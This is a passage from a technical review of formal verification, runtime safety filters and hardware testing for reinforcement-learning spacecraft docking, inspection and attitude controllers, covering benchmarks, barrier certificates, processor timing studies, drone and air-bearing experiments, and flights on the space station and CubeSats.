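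One solution is that any deputy that loses contact stops thrusting, so the others can predict its path. This is safe only if that path is already clear. Stephenson and Schaub's filter ensures that it is clear within the filter's model of the orbit, whereas the 2023 study's rule for drifting deputies looks only 500 s ahead. Guffanti and D'Amico (2022), in *Passively-Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Optimal Control with Application to Distributed Space Systems*, plan paths on which any spacecraft in a group can suddenly lose control without causing a collision. They replace many separate checks along each drifting path with a single function, which makes planning faster.

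Deputies could also retreat to closed natural motion orbits, but being safe from the chief does not make them safe from each other. If one parks 100 m above the chief and another 105 m above it, they start only 5 m apart. Because the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations are linear, the position of one deputy relative to the other also follows a closed ellipse. The test for a safe parking orbit therefore works for pairs as well:

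```
(x1 - x2)² + ((y1 - y2) / 2)²  ≥  (10 m)²
```

The deputies could check this once, while they are still in contact, but they would need a wider margin and an occasional correction to allow for drift.

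## Proving the policy safe before flight

Engineers can check the policy's commands in flight with a filter, or they can prove on the ground that a deputy starting from any state in a chosen region will never break a limit, given the policy and the equations of motion. Such a proof can also cover liveness, the property that something good eventually happens, which for docking means that the deputy reaches the chief. A filter guarantees only safety, and a deputy can stay away from the chief forever without breaking any speed or collision rule.

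### Enclosing every possible flight

A simulation follows one starting state at a time. Closed-loop reachability analysis follows a whole set of them:

1. Enclose all the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Calculate bounds on the thrust that the network could output for any state in the box.
3. Apply the equations of motion to those states and thrusts, and enclose every state that could result after one timestep.
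4. Check that the new enclosure contains no unsafe state, then repeat from step 2.

If no enclosure up to the last step contains an unsafe state, every flight from the starting set obeys the limit. An oversized enclosure doesn't make the proof wrong, but if it contains an unsafe state, the analysis cannot show whether the deputy could reach that state.

The network's neurons make step 2 difficult. A ReLU neuron, the simplest common type, passes a positive input through and outputs zero for a negative one. If its input has the same sign everywhere in the box, the neuron is exactly linear there. Otherwise the software must enclose its output between two straight lines, which adds some error.

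A larger error can come from treating the state and the thrust as if they were unrelated. Suppose the deputy's velocity along one axis is between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s, and a simple controller brakes with 1.2 N for every 1 m/s of velocity. Ignoring natural motion, one second of a 12 kg deputy's flight looks like this:

```
velocity now:                    -0.28  to 0.28  m/s
thrust / mass:                   -0.028 to 0.028 m/s²
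velocity after 1 s, enclosure:   -0.308 to 0.308 m/s
velocity after 1 s, in reality:  -0.252 to 0.252 m/s
```

The controller always slows the deputy down, but the enclosure grows because its calculation combines the highest velocity with the thrust applied at the lowest, a pair that never occurs. After 40 steps, with thrust capped at 1 N, the enclosure includes speeds of up to 3.2 m/s, while the real deputy has slowed to 4 mm/s or less.

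Better methods carry a formula that links the thrust to the state. They can also split the starting set into smaller boxes, but halving the range of each of four state variables produces 16 boxes, and halving again produces 256. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that methods that push sets forward step by step lose too much precision, while those that encode the network and the dynamics as one large optimization problem are precise but cannot handle large networks.

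Their own method unrolls the whole flight into a single graph and bounds it from start to finish, which preserves the links between timesteps. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the range of a state variable or considers a neuron's on and off cases separately. Graphics processors can handle many of these cases in parallel.

### The docking benchmark

Each year, developers of verification software compare their tools on a shared set of neural-network control problems at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. One of the 12 problems in the latest round, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, is AFRL's two-dimensional docking task:

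| | |
|---|---|
| Network | two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning |
| Starting position | 70 to 106 m from the chief along both x and y |
| Starting velocity | −0.28 to 0.28 m/s along each axis |
| Property to prove | speed never exceeds 0.2 m/s + 2n × distance |
| Duration | 40 steps of 1 s |

None of the four tools proved the docking policy safe for the full problem. CORA gave no answer after 95 s because its enclosure of the reachable states "explodes over time", although simulated flights looked stable. JuliaReach also failed on the full problem, but in about 7 s it proved the policy safe for a version with half the range of starting velocities. CROWN-Reach and immrax have no listed result for docking.

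Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, the only nonlinear property in the competition. The starting set probably matters too. At its nearest corner, 99 m from the chief, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s, and a deputy with the highest starting velocity along both axes is moving at 0.396 m/s. If it is heading inward, the network must add no more than about 0.06 N of inward thrust per axis in the first second to stay within the limit, though it can command up to 1 N. A proof therefore needs very tight bounds on the network's output. In JuliaReach's smaller set, the highest starting speed is 0.198 m/s, so the margin below the limit is 28 times as large.

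Even a full proof would cover only a small part of an approach, because a deputy that obeys the speed limit travels at most about 20 m in 40 s and would still be far from the chief.

Another problem in the competition suggests that the training method can make a network easier to verify. A simulated robot has to drive around an obstacle, and the organisers provide two controllers of the same size. CORA took 412 s to verify the one trained in the usual way, on single points, and 2.3 s to verify the one trained on sets of states.

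### Changing the policy to suit the proof

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Newell and colleagues at Stanford, AFRL and elsewhere applied the same idea to docking. They started with AFRL's original policy, which also had two layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow and found real counterexamples for many regions. In one counterexample, the deputy started about 0.7 m from the chief and flew steadily away for many steps before turning back.

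They retrained the policy with 20 neurons per layer and replaced its smooth activation functions with ReLU. They also removed the speed and speed limit from its observations, started it within 5 m of the chief, and rewarded it for reducing the Manhattan distance, |x| + |y|, which is easier to verify than the straight-line distance.

The team tried three kinds of reachability analysis on the docking task, and all three failed. They could not find a sequence of forward enclosures that ended entirely inside the docking region, or compute large enough sets of earlier states when working backward from it. The third method divided the states into a grid and recorded which cells the deputy could reach from each one. It produced false paths, because the deputy might enter a cell at one point when the next step in the path was possible only from another. These false paths made every cell appear to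 have a route out of the grid.

K-induction was more successful. It starts from an arbitrary state and checks what must be true k steps later, so it doesn't have to follow the whole flight. The researchers proved that either the Manhattan distance or the speed (also measured as a sum over the axes) must fall within k steps. The proof covers positions up to 25 m from the chief along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 m/s. It divided this region into 71 subregions and needed at most 12 steps. The median subregion took 1.8 s to verify and the slowest took 72 minutes. The subregions nearest the chief were the hardest.

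This does not prove that the deputy docks. A deputy that repeatedly flew past the chief without docking would also satisfy the property, because its distance falls on the way in and its speed falls on the way out. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that they also need to prove that a deputy moving towards the chief keeps getting closer, and leave that proof for future work.

### Learning a certificate with the policy

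The most complete proof comes from a related paper. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, train a second network, the certificate, which gives every state a value V. It has to meet three conditions:

```
Starting states:                       V ≤ β
Unsafe states:                         V ≥ α,  where α > β
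States outside the goal with V ≤ β:    V falls by at least ε at each step
```

V starts at or below β and can only fall until the deputy docks, so the deputy never reaches an unsafe state, where V would be at least α. V also has a lower bound, so it cannot fall forever, and the deputy must eventually reach the goal. The certificate is therefore both a barrier function and a measure of progress. Each condition involves at most one timestep, so the verifier does not have to compute enclosures over a long flight, during which they would grow.

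The policy has two layers of 20 neurons, and the certificate has two layers of 30. The researchers train the policy and certificate together, then use a verifier called Marabou to search for states that break a condition. If it finds one, they add nearby states to the training data and train again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists, or after 12 hours.

In its basic form, this succeeded in only one of 25 trials, for a deputy that starts within 1 m of the chief along each axis. The researchers then fixed the certificate's values in the goal and unsafe regions, so the network no longer had to learn them. This extended the proof to 3 m, but every trial at 4 and 5 m ran out of time.

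To go further, they built a chain of policies, each with its own certificate. The first policy takes the deputy from a small region to the goal. The second takes it from a larger region to states that the first can handle, and so on. Each row below gives the fastest chain for that region, with five trials of its last stage:

| Starting region along each axis | Policies in the chain | Total time | Successful trials |
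|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 m | 1 | 1.0 hour | 2 of 5 |
| ±5 m | 2 | 1.8 hours | 5 of 5 |
| ±7 m | 3 | 2.5 hours | 5 of 5 |
| ±9 m | 4 | 3.6 hours | 5 of 5 |
| ±11 m | 5 | 5.7 hours | 5 of 5 |

These times count only the fastest trial at each stage, so the real computing cost was several times higher.

The final result is a proof that a deputy starting at rest anywhere in the 22 m square will reach a 0.7 m square around the chief. On the way, it never exceeds the distance-dependent speed limit or goes more than 12 m from the chief along either axis. To make the speed limit suitable for the verifier, the researchers replaced its curves with straight pieces, with almost no loss of accuracy.

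Ordinary training did not reliably produce networks that obeyed the speed limit. In 4,000 simulated runs per network, nearly every network with at least eight neurons per layer docked every time. But the share of runs that obeyed the speed limit ranged from 5% to 100%, with no clear relation to network size.

The guarantee sets almost no useful limit on how long docking takes. V has to fall by only 0.0000001 per step, so with the paper's values the proof allows at least 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one step per second. Simulated dockings typically took 50 to 60 steps. Rounding the deputy's position could also cancel such a small decrease, because in single-precision arithmetic, which many onboard computers use, neighbouring numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart.

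### Three dimensions, attitude and inspection

The proved region is tiny compared with the region covered by the usual docking task, in which the deputy starts 100 to 150 m away. In Hamilton and colleagues' 2022 study, a deputy counted as docked at 20 m, which is still outside the proved region. Hobbs and colleagues, whose programme supported the work, call the result a state-of-the-art achievement that also shows the method's limits. The method works only for policies with few observations and actions, and only when the dynamics are relatively simple.

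Attitude control has a verified example, but it is an easy one. In the 2026 competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took between 3 and 8 s to verify a network that controls a rigid body's orientation. The network has three layers of 64 neurons and learned by imitating a conventional controller. Each of the six state variables starts in a range only 0.01 wide, and the proof shows only that the body avoids one small set of states for 3 s.

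For harder docking problems, *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) uses neural networks to represent the set of states from which a spacecraft can dock safely. Grids are impractical in high dimensions because the number of cells multiplies with every added variable. But the learned set is an approximation, so it must be checked before it can serve as a proof.

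*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses a conventional controller instead of a neural policy. A language model proposes numerical parameters for the controller and its certificate, and a verifier checks them. The search keeps candidates with better guarantees, including a shorter proved docking time, which the learned certificates lack. The language model runs only during design, not in flight.

Inspection would be much harder to verify than docking. Proving that an inspection policy always finishes would require modeling the lighting and tracking which of the 99 points the deputy has seen, over more than a thousand timesteps.

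### Proof and filter compared

Both approaches can show that the deputy obeys a speed limit, but they differ in what else they offer and what they cost:

| | Proof before flight | Filter in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees docking | yes, from the proved region | no |
| Largest case so far | two-dimensional docking from 11 m | inspection with position and attitude control, 13 limits |
| Suitable policies | small networks trained for verification | any |
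| After retraining | engineers must repeat the proof | no change needed |
| Work on board | none beyond running the policy | a check at every step |
| Typical failure | no proof, discovered on the ground | no safe command or a blocked mission, discovered in flight |

Repeating a proof takes hours of computing, which is practical if engineers retrain the policy only occasionally. The larger problem is that a retrained policy may end up with no proof at all, as happened in the trials that ran out of time. A filter avoids this uncertainty, but its corrections can prevent the policy from finishing, as in some of Stephenson and Schaub's runs with two inspectors.

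Both approaches usually rely on the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations and exact measurements, so neither is more realistic than the other. Engineers can allow for bounded errors in either approach, but in a proof these errors enlarge the enclosure at every step and make an already difficult calculation harder.

If a larger-than-expected push carries the deputy out of the proved region, the proof no longer applies. A filter can still respond to the new state and may be able to bring the deputy back within its limits, provided its measurements are right.

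### Using both

During docking, a collision filter could protect any policy on the long approach, while the proof covers the last few metres, where the filter would interfere with docking. The deputy would stop about 10.5 m from the chief, just outside a 10 m collision radius but inside the proved region. After checking its navigation, as visiting vehicles do at the space station's hold points, it would switch off the collision rule and dock using the verified policy.

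None of these studies tested this arrangement. It would guarantee docking only from the hold point onward, since the filter cannot guarantee that the deputy gets there. The existing proof also covers only two dimensions, so the deputy would need another controller for sideways motion. Engineers would then have to prove that the two controllers are safe together.

The speed filter could stay on during the final approach to guard against faults. It should be a switching filter, which acts only at the limit. If the model and measurements are accurate, the verified policy never triggers such a filter. An intervention would therefore be strong evidence of a fault in a sensor, a thruster or the software, and the deputy could abandon the docking.

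A verified policy could also serve as a filter's backup controller. Its certificate would define the states from which the policy can safely take over, and the onboard computer could check V by evaluating a network of only 60 hidden neurons. Mandal and colleagues plan to make their certificates work with shielding, a form of runtime filtering.

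## Testing on flight processors, laboratory vehicles and in orbit

Proofs and simulations depend on a mathematical model of the spacecraft, and hardware tests can show where that model is wrong. In their 2026 framework for testing spacecraft autonomy, Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which operators will not give a new system much flight time until they trust it, but have little reason to trust it until it has flown. To narrow the gap, engineers start with simulation, then add the flight processor, real sensors and actuators, and a laboratory vehicle before testing in orbit.

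The table lists the main hardware tests of learned controllers and filters. None of them involved a safety filter correcting a learned policy's commands on a satellite.

| Test | Real | Simulated | Learned policy in control | Filter able to change commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft processors, 2024 | processors and software | the deputy's state | no, it only calculated commands | yes, but no vehicle carried them out |
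| Drones, 2024 | drones and position measurements | orbital motion, thrusters, chief | in 7 of 9 runs | in 6 of 9 runs |
| Turning platform at Georgia Tech | the platform's rotation | the forbidden zone | no, a person | yes |
| Astrobee robot on the space station, 2025 | robot and weightlessness | nothing | yes | only by switching to the standard controller |
| AFRL's CubeSat, 2026 | the whole satellite | nothing | yes | no, it only ran alongside |

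### Timing the filter on spacecraft processors

Radiation in space can corrupt data and make processors malfunction. In their account of the STARS programme, Hobbs and colleagues say that the most radiation-resistant processors are often a decade or more behind those used on Earth. An optimization filter could run too slowly on these processors because it solves a new optimization problem at every step.

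In their 2024 timing study, Dunlap and colleagues used four processors. Three were NVIDIA Jetson boards, ordinary commercial products suited to shorter missions in low orbit. The fourth, the Unibap iX10, tolerates some radiation. Each processor received a list of states from the inspection task and calculated a command for each state. Nothing moved in response to the commands, so the study measured only how quickly the processors calculated them.

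The filters enforced six limits on position and speed. The implicit filter simulated 20 s of the backup controller, in steps of 1 s or 10 s. The discrete filter checked the state 1 s or 10 s ahead, which required a slower, nonlinear solver. In the table, the typical time is the average of the middle half of the results, and the filter times are for random thrust requests:

| | Jetson boards, typical | Jetson boards, slowest | iX10, typical | iX10, slowest |
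|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.8 to 1.3 ms | 5.3 ms | 0.025 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Explicit filter | 2.8 to 6.9 ms | 148 ms | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Implicit filter, 10 s steps | 5.6 to 8.1 ms | 19 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Implicit filter, 1 s steps | 12 to 22 ms | 64 ms | 5.5 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Discrete filter | 14 to 36 ms | 579 ms | 4 to 15 ms | 60 s (cut off) |

These figures exclude one result for the implicit filter with 10 s steps on the Jetson AGX Xavier, which had a typical time of 35 ms and a slowest time of 543 ms. The original entry is probably mislabelled, because those times almost match the discrete filter's on the same board, and the implicit filter took only 6 ms even with the policy added.

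Dunlap and colleagues estimate that inspection needs at most ten decisions per second, which allows 100 ms for each. They conclude that every filter except the discrete one meets this limit. However, the explicit filter's time of 148 ms on the Jetson Orin Nano exceeds it, though that figure came from a group of states that included some outside the safe set.

In the study's tables, only the explicit filter and the implicit filter with 10 s steps stayed under 2 ms, and only on the iX10. The explicit filter combined with the policy once took 1.998 ms on that processor. The tables therefore do not support the more optimistic STARS account, which puts the slowest times for most filters "well below 2 milliseconds" on both kinds of processor.

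A 148 ms delay would hardly matter to a filter that runs once per second, as in AFRL's 2024 inspection study. But a 60 s delay could be disastrous, because if the thrusters held 1 N along one axis for that long, the deputy's speed would change by 5 m/s.

A run could take longer than the slowest one observed. Each configuration ran 1,000 times on the Jetson boards and 10,000 times on the iX10, equivalent to less than two minutes and about 17 minutes of flight, respectively, at ten decisions per second. A spacecraft's processor would also have to run other software. The study did not test radiation-hardened processors, the kind most resistant to radiation, or the larger filter that enforces 13 limits on position and orientation.

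The iX10 ran compiled C++ code in simple scripts, while the Jetson boards ran Python and passed messages through robotics software, so the results also do not show that the iX10 is the faster chip.

### How the policy affects the filter's speed

On the Jetson AGX Orin, the discrete filter with 10 s steps typically took 22 ms to handle a random thrust request. When a trained policy made the requests, the policy and filter together took only 9.5 ms. The researchers attribute the difference to the trained policy being more likely to request a safe thrust, which lets the solver find a solution sooner.

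On the iX10, the explicit filter was already so fast that safer requests saved no noticeable time. Adding the policy raised the total time from 0.118 to 0.144 ms, an increase of about the time the policy takes to run by itself.

The choice of policy made a much larger difference to the discrete filter's slowest times on the iX10. The filter and policy never took more than 62 ms when the policy received all 11 observations, but they reached the 60 s cut-off in three of the eight configurations when the policy received only position and velocity. Engineers who retrain a policy would therefore have to repeat the timing tests for this filter, even though its safety formulas have not changed. Those tests should include unsafe requests, because a late correction does the most harm when the request is dangerous.

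### Making a drone move like a spacecraft

AFRL's Local Intelligent Network of Collaborative Satellites (LINCS) laboratory uses quadrotors, drones with four rotors, in place of spacecraft. They fly inside a cage that represents Hill's frame:

1. A simulator calculates the deputy's orbital motion, including the effect of the Earth's bulge.
2. Software shrinks the path to fit the cage and speeds it up.
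3. The drone follows the path while cameras measure its actual position.
4. In a closed-loop run, software scales the measurements back up and sends them to the policy and filter. In an open-loop run, the policy and filter receive only the simulated state.

In the most common scaling, 65 m in space became 1 m in the cage, and 10 s became 1 s, so a drone flying at about 5 cm/s represented a deputy moving at 0.3 m/s. The scaling also magnified the drone's errors. A drone 1.5 cm off course made the deputy appear 1 m off course. An error of 1 cm/s in the drone's speed became 6.5 cm/s, about a fifth of the deputy's speed limit at 50 m.

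A separate laboratory filter, based on how drones fly, keeps the drones from hitting the walls or each other, so researchers can test unverified controllers without damaging the equipment.

### Nine inspection runs

*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* reports six open-loop runs and three closed-loop runs, all starting at rest, 48 m from the chief. The researchers had trained the policies without a filter and did not retrain them for the laboratory. The policies issued one command every 10 s during training, but 2.5 to 5 commands per second of simulated time in the laboratory.

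In the first open-loop run, a policy without a filter circled the chief. It inspected almost every point within 350 s, using less than 5 m/s of delta-v, but kept burning fuel to find the last few. With the filter on, the same policy used 10 m/s less delta-v but missed some points. In AFRL's 2024 study of position and attitude control, though, the filtered policies used more fuel. The filter probably saved fuel here by slowing down an unusually wasteful policy, which had averaged 74 m/s per inspection in simulation.

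To test the collision rule, the researchers used a conventional controller that steered straight at the chief. In the open-loop run, the filter stopped the simulated deputy 10 m from the chief, as intended. The drone did not follow the path exactly and crossed the limit. The filter could not correct this because it did not receive the drone's position.

In the closed-loop run, the filter did receive that position, and both the simulated deputy and the drone crossed the limit. They then stayed close to 10 m from the chief instead of continuing towards it. The researchers attribute this to the barrier function, which can push a system back towards the safe set. However, the printed collision formula is undefined inside 10 m, so the software must have handled that case differently.

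The other two closed-loop runs used a learned policy, one with the spacecraft filter and one without. In the run without it, the noisy measurements made the thrust jump back and forth. After one circuit of the chief, the drone drifted towards a wall and the laboratory filter had to intervene. Much the same happened with the spacecraft filter on. That filter's outer boundary was 1,000 m from the chief, or about 15 m at the scale of the cage, so it could not keep the drone away from the walls.

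According to the STARS account, the controller in these tests kept performing its task while staying within its safety limits. This overstates the results, given the closed-loop collision test. The original paper suggests using a filter that accounts for disturbances.

### What drones leave out

The drones' errors come from air, rotors and motion capture, whereas a spacecraft may have a thruster that delivers too little force or a navigation error that persists for hours, as on DART. The deputy's thrusters existed only in software, and the simulation assumed that the deputy always faced the chief. One run per configuration is also too few to estimate a failure rate reliably.

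Laboratory tests are useful for finding practical problems, such as a policy that reacts badly to noise. The STARS team connected its operator interface to the laboratory so that users could swap policies or change safety limits during a run.

Other equipment can test sensor tracking and contact, which the LINCS runs did not. At the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, two robotic arms move mock satellites along simulated orbits to test whether a sensor can track markers. According to the 2026 framework, low-friction surfaces are particularly useful for studying contact, which matters in docking because a small bump can push two free-floating objects apart.

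### Air-bearing platforms

An air bearing supports a vehicle on a thin layer of air with almost no friction. The vehicle's own actuators push or turn it, so the test includes their real response.

Georgia Tech used its ASTROS platform, which has five degrees of freedom, to test a filter that keeps a sensor from pointing into forbidden zones. A person with a joystick acted as the untrusted controller. A green laser showed where the sensor was pointing, and a ring marked the edge of the forbidden cone. Hobbs and colleagues report that the filter kept the sensor out of the cone, but they give no figures.

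The joystick is a good way to challenge the filter because a person can deliberately aim at the forbidden zone. But the test did not involve a learned policy, so it does not show how the filter would work with one.

The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) tested a learned policy on an Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 cm wide that moves by blowing air with electric fans. The robot could slide in two directions and turn about one axis on a granite table 2 m square at NASA's Ames Research Center. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer* that the policy moved the robot 0.3 m as commanded. The robot drifted sideways and turned more than it should have, but stayed within Astrobee's normal limits for success.

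The table test also showed that the policy could run on the robot's own computer. The policy had to use less than 1 MB of memory, according to Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*. Its network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the same size as AFRL's docking policies from 2022.

### A learned controller on the space station

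On 27 May 2025, NRL used the policy to control an Astrobee robot inside the International Space Station. The robot was weightless and could move and turn in every direction. The policy replaced the robot's standard controller and directly set the force and torque.

The team had trained the policy in 10,000 parallel simulations. Training began with an easy move of fixed length and became harder over 22 levels, as the destinations, orientations and masses became more varied. The team varied the mass because it did not know whether the robot would be carrying a payload. In simulated tests, the robot succeeded if it finished within 10 cm and 20° of its target. The policy that flew succeeded in 92% of tests, and in 89% when the robot's mass varied between almost zero and twice its normal value. A policy trained without the levels succeeded in only about 10%.

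The flight test lasted about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres:

1. Undock and move 0.5 m away.
2. Turn 20° in one direction.
3. Turn 20° in the other direction.
4. Move another 0.5 m.
5. Move into position for docking.
6. Try to dock, which failed.
7. Return to the docking position.
8. Dock successfully.

The team could not determine why the first docking failed, but suspects an error in the robot's estimate of its position. When the position error became too large, the software automatically switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started the second attempt, and the robot docked during a loss of signal.

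This safeguard was a simple switching filter that could take control from a learned policy. But it reacted only after an error had occurred and did not predict whether the robot could still stop safely. The standard controller it switched to used the same position estimate as the policy, so a large error in that estimate could have made the backup fail too, as DART's collision avoidance system did.

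NRL also penalized high speeds during training. In GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*, Roxana Leontie of NRL describes control barrier functions as a way to keep a robot out of unsafe states, but she does not list them among the safeguards for this test.

The policy was less accurate in flight than the standard controller was in a simulation run for comparison. Chapin and colleagues see the main advantage of learning as the ability to train for many different conditions. The test was too short to measure reliability. If each manoeuvre had a 92% chance of success, the chance of at least one failure in eight manoeuvres would be about 49%.

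In the Tech Briefs video *Motion in Space*, the team recalls having only five minutes and completing one manoeuvre without human input. The paper's list of eight manoeuvres, including the operator's restart, is more detailed and probably more reliable.

### Learned control of satellites

The University of Würzburg tested learned control outside the station on a small satellite called InnoCube. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a controller that was trained entirely in simulation and then pointed the satellite in repeated manoeuvres in orbit. The researchers compared it with the satellite's standard controller under the same conditions and found its pointing robust. The network directly commanded the reaction wheels and the magnetorquers, which are electromagnets that turn a satellite by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field.

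Another CubeSat used a neural network to recognise the Moon in thermal images and turned to follow it. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports 12 experiments over about a year, using a commercial NVIDIA Jetson processor. The network supplied information to the control system, so the experiments tested learned vision rather than a learned control policy. They also showed that a Jetson can both train and run a network in low orbit.

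On 28 July 2026, AFRL (2026) announced that a network trained by reinforcement learning had controlled a CubeSat's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. The satellite did not inspect or dock with anything. The 2026 testing framework appears to describe the same flight in more detail.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the task was to point a sensor in a fixed direction in Hill's frame and turn it away when the Sun came too close. The network chose a series of target orientations, and the satellite's normal control system commanded the reaction wheels to reach them. This arrangement is easier to test safely, but it gives the network less direct control than Würzburg's network had.

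### What the ground tests caught

Before the flight, the team ran thousands of basic simulations, ten tests on the spacecraft processor and eight tests that included control hardware. In both kinds of hardware test, a simulated satellite responded to the network's commands and returned its new state, whereas the 2024 timing study took every state from a list.

The processor tests showed that the network was sending new targets before the satellite had settled from the previous turn, so the team reduced the command rate. They also found an error in the calculation of the targets. A timing test alone could easily have missed both problems, because the computer would still have produced its answers quickly.

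The later tests added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board and a set of reaction wheels, but a computer still simulated how the satellite turned. The team had not yet introduced deliberate faults or measured the forces the actuators produced.

The simulated and real orientations usually differed by less than 5°, with the largest differences just after big turns. The researchers compared them after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The comparison shows that their models could reproduce the flight, which is easier than predicting it days in advance.

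### The filter and watchdog in shadow mode

The satellite had to keep the sensor within 30° of its target direction and at least 45° from the Sun. The sensor stayed at least 45° from the Sun throughout, but after about 1,250 s it was pointing more than 30° from the target direction. The network may not have been at fault, because no orientation can satisfy both requirements when the Sun is less than 15° from the target direction.

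A statistical monitor called BetterNet ran alongside the network. It uses patterns in the activity of the network's neurons to estimate the probability that the satellite will meet its requirements. The team had fitted BetterNet to simulated flights. It also produces an outlier score that rises when the situation differs from those simulations.

The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 s, roughly 350 s before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. The outlier score stayed low, which suggests that the conditions were similar to those in the watchdog's training data. A 350 s warning is useful, but one event is not enough to show how often the watchdog raises false alarms or misses a problem. The Sun's movement is predictable, so a simple calculation of angles might have given the same warning. A fault that cannot be predicted from geometry, such as a weak reaction wheel,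 would be a harder test.

AFRL's safety filter ran in shadow mode, where it checked the network's commands but could not change them. This protects the satellite from errors in the filter and shows when the filter would have intervened. But after the first command that the filter would have changed, the record no longer shows what would have happened with the filter in control.

Hobbs and colleagues left the full analysis of the filter's performance for a later paper, so the flight provides evidence about the network and the watchdog, but not yet about how well the filter works in orbit.

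Having the network set targets also affects which kind of filter can protect it. According to the 2026 framework, a filter that can change only those targets cannot directly enforce limits on torque or speed and tends to intervene more than necessary. An optimization filter like the one McQuinn and colleagues simulated needs access to the wheel commands.

### Plans for further flights

AFRL plans more complex autonomous operations on future flights, but its announcement gives no date and does not mention inspection or docking. In the GovCIO Media article, NRL's Samantha Chapin says the team hopes to test reinforcement learning on a CubeSat or another small spacecraft.

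Hobbs and colleagues expect engineers to keep training policies on the ground for now, which leaves plenty of time to test them. Later, engineers may continue training a policy on the ground with new data and send updates to the satellite. If spacecraft eventually train their own policies in orbit, engineers will have much less time to test them, and safety will depend heavily on the watchdog and filter.
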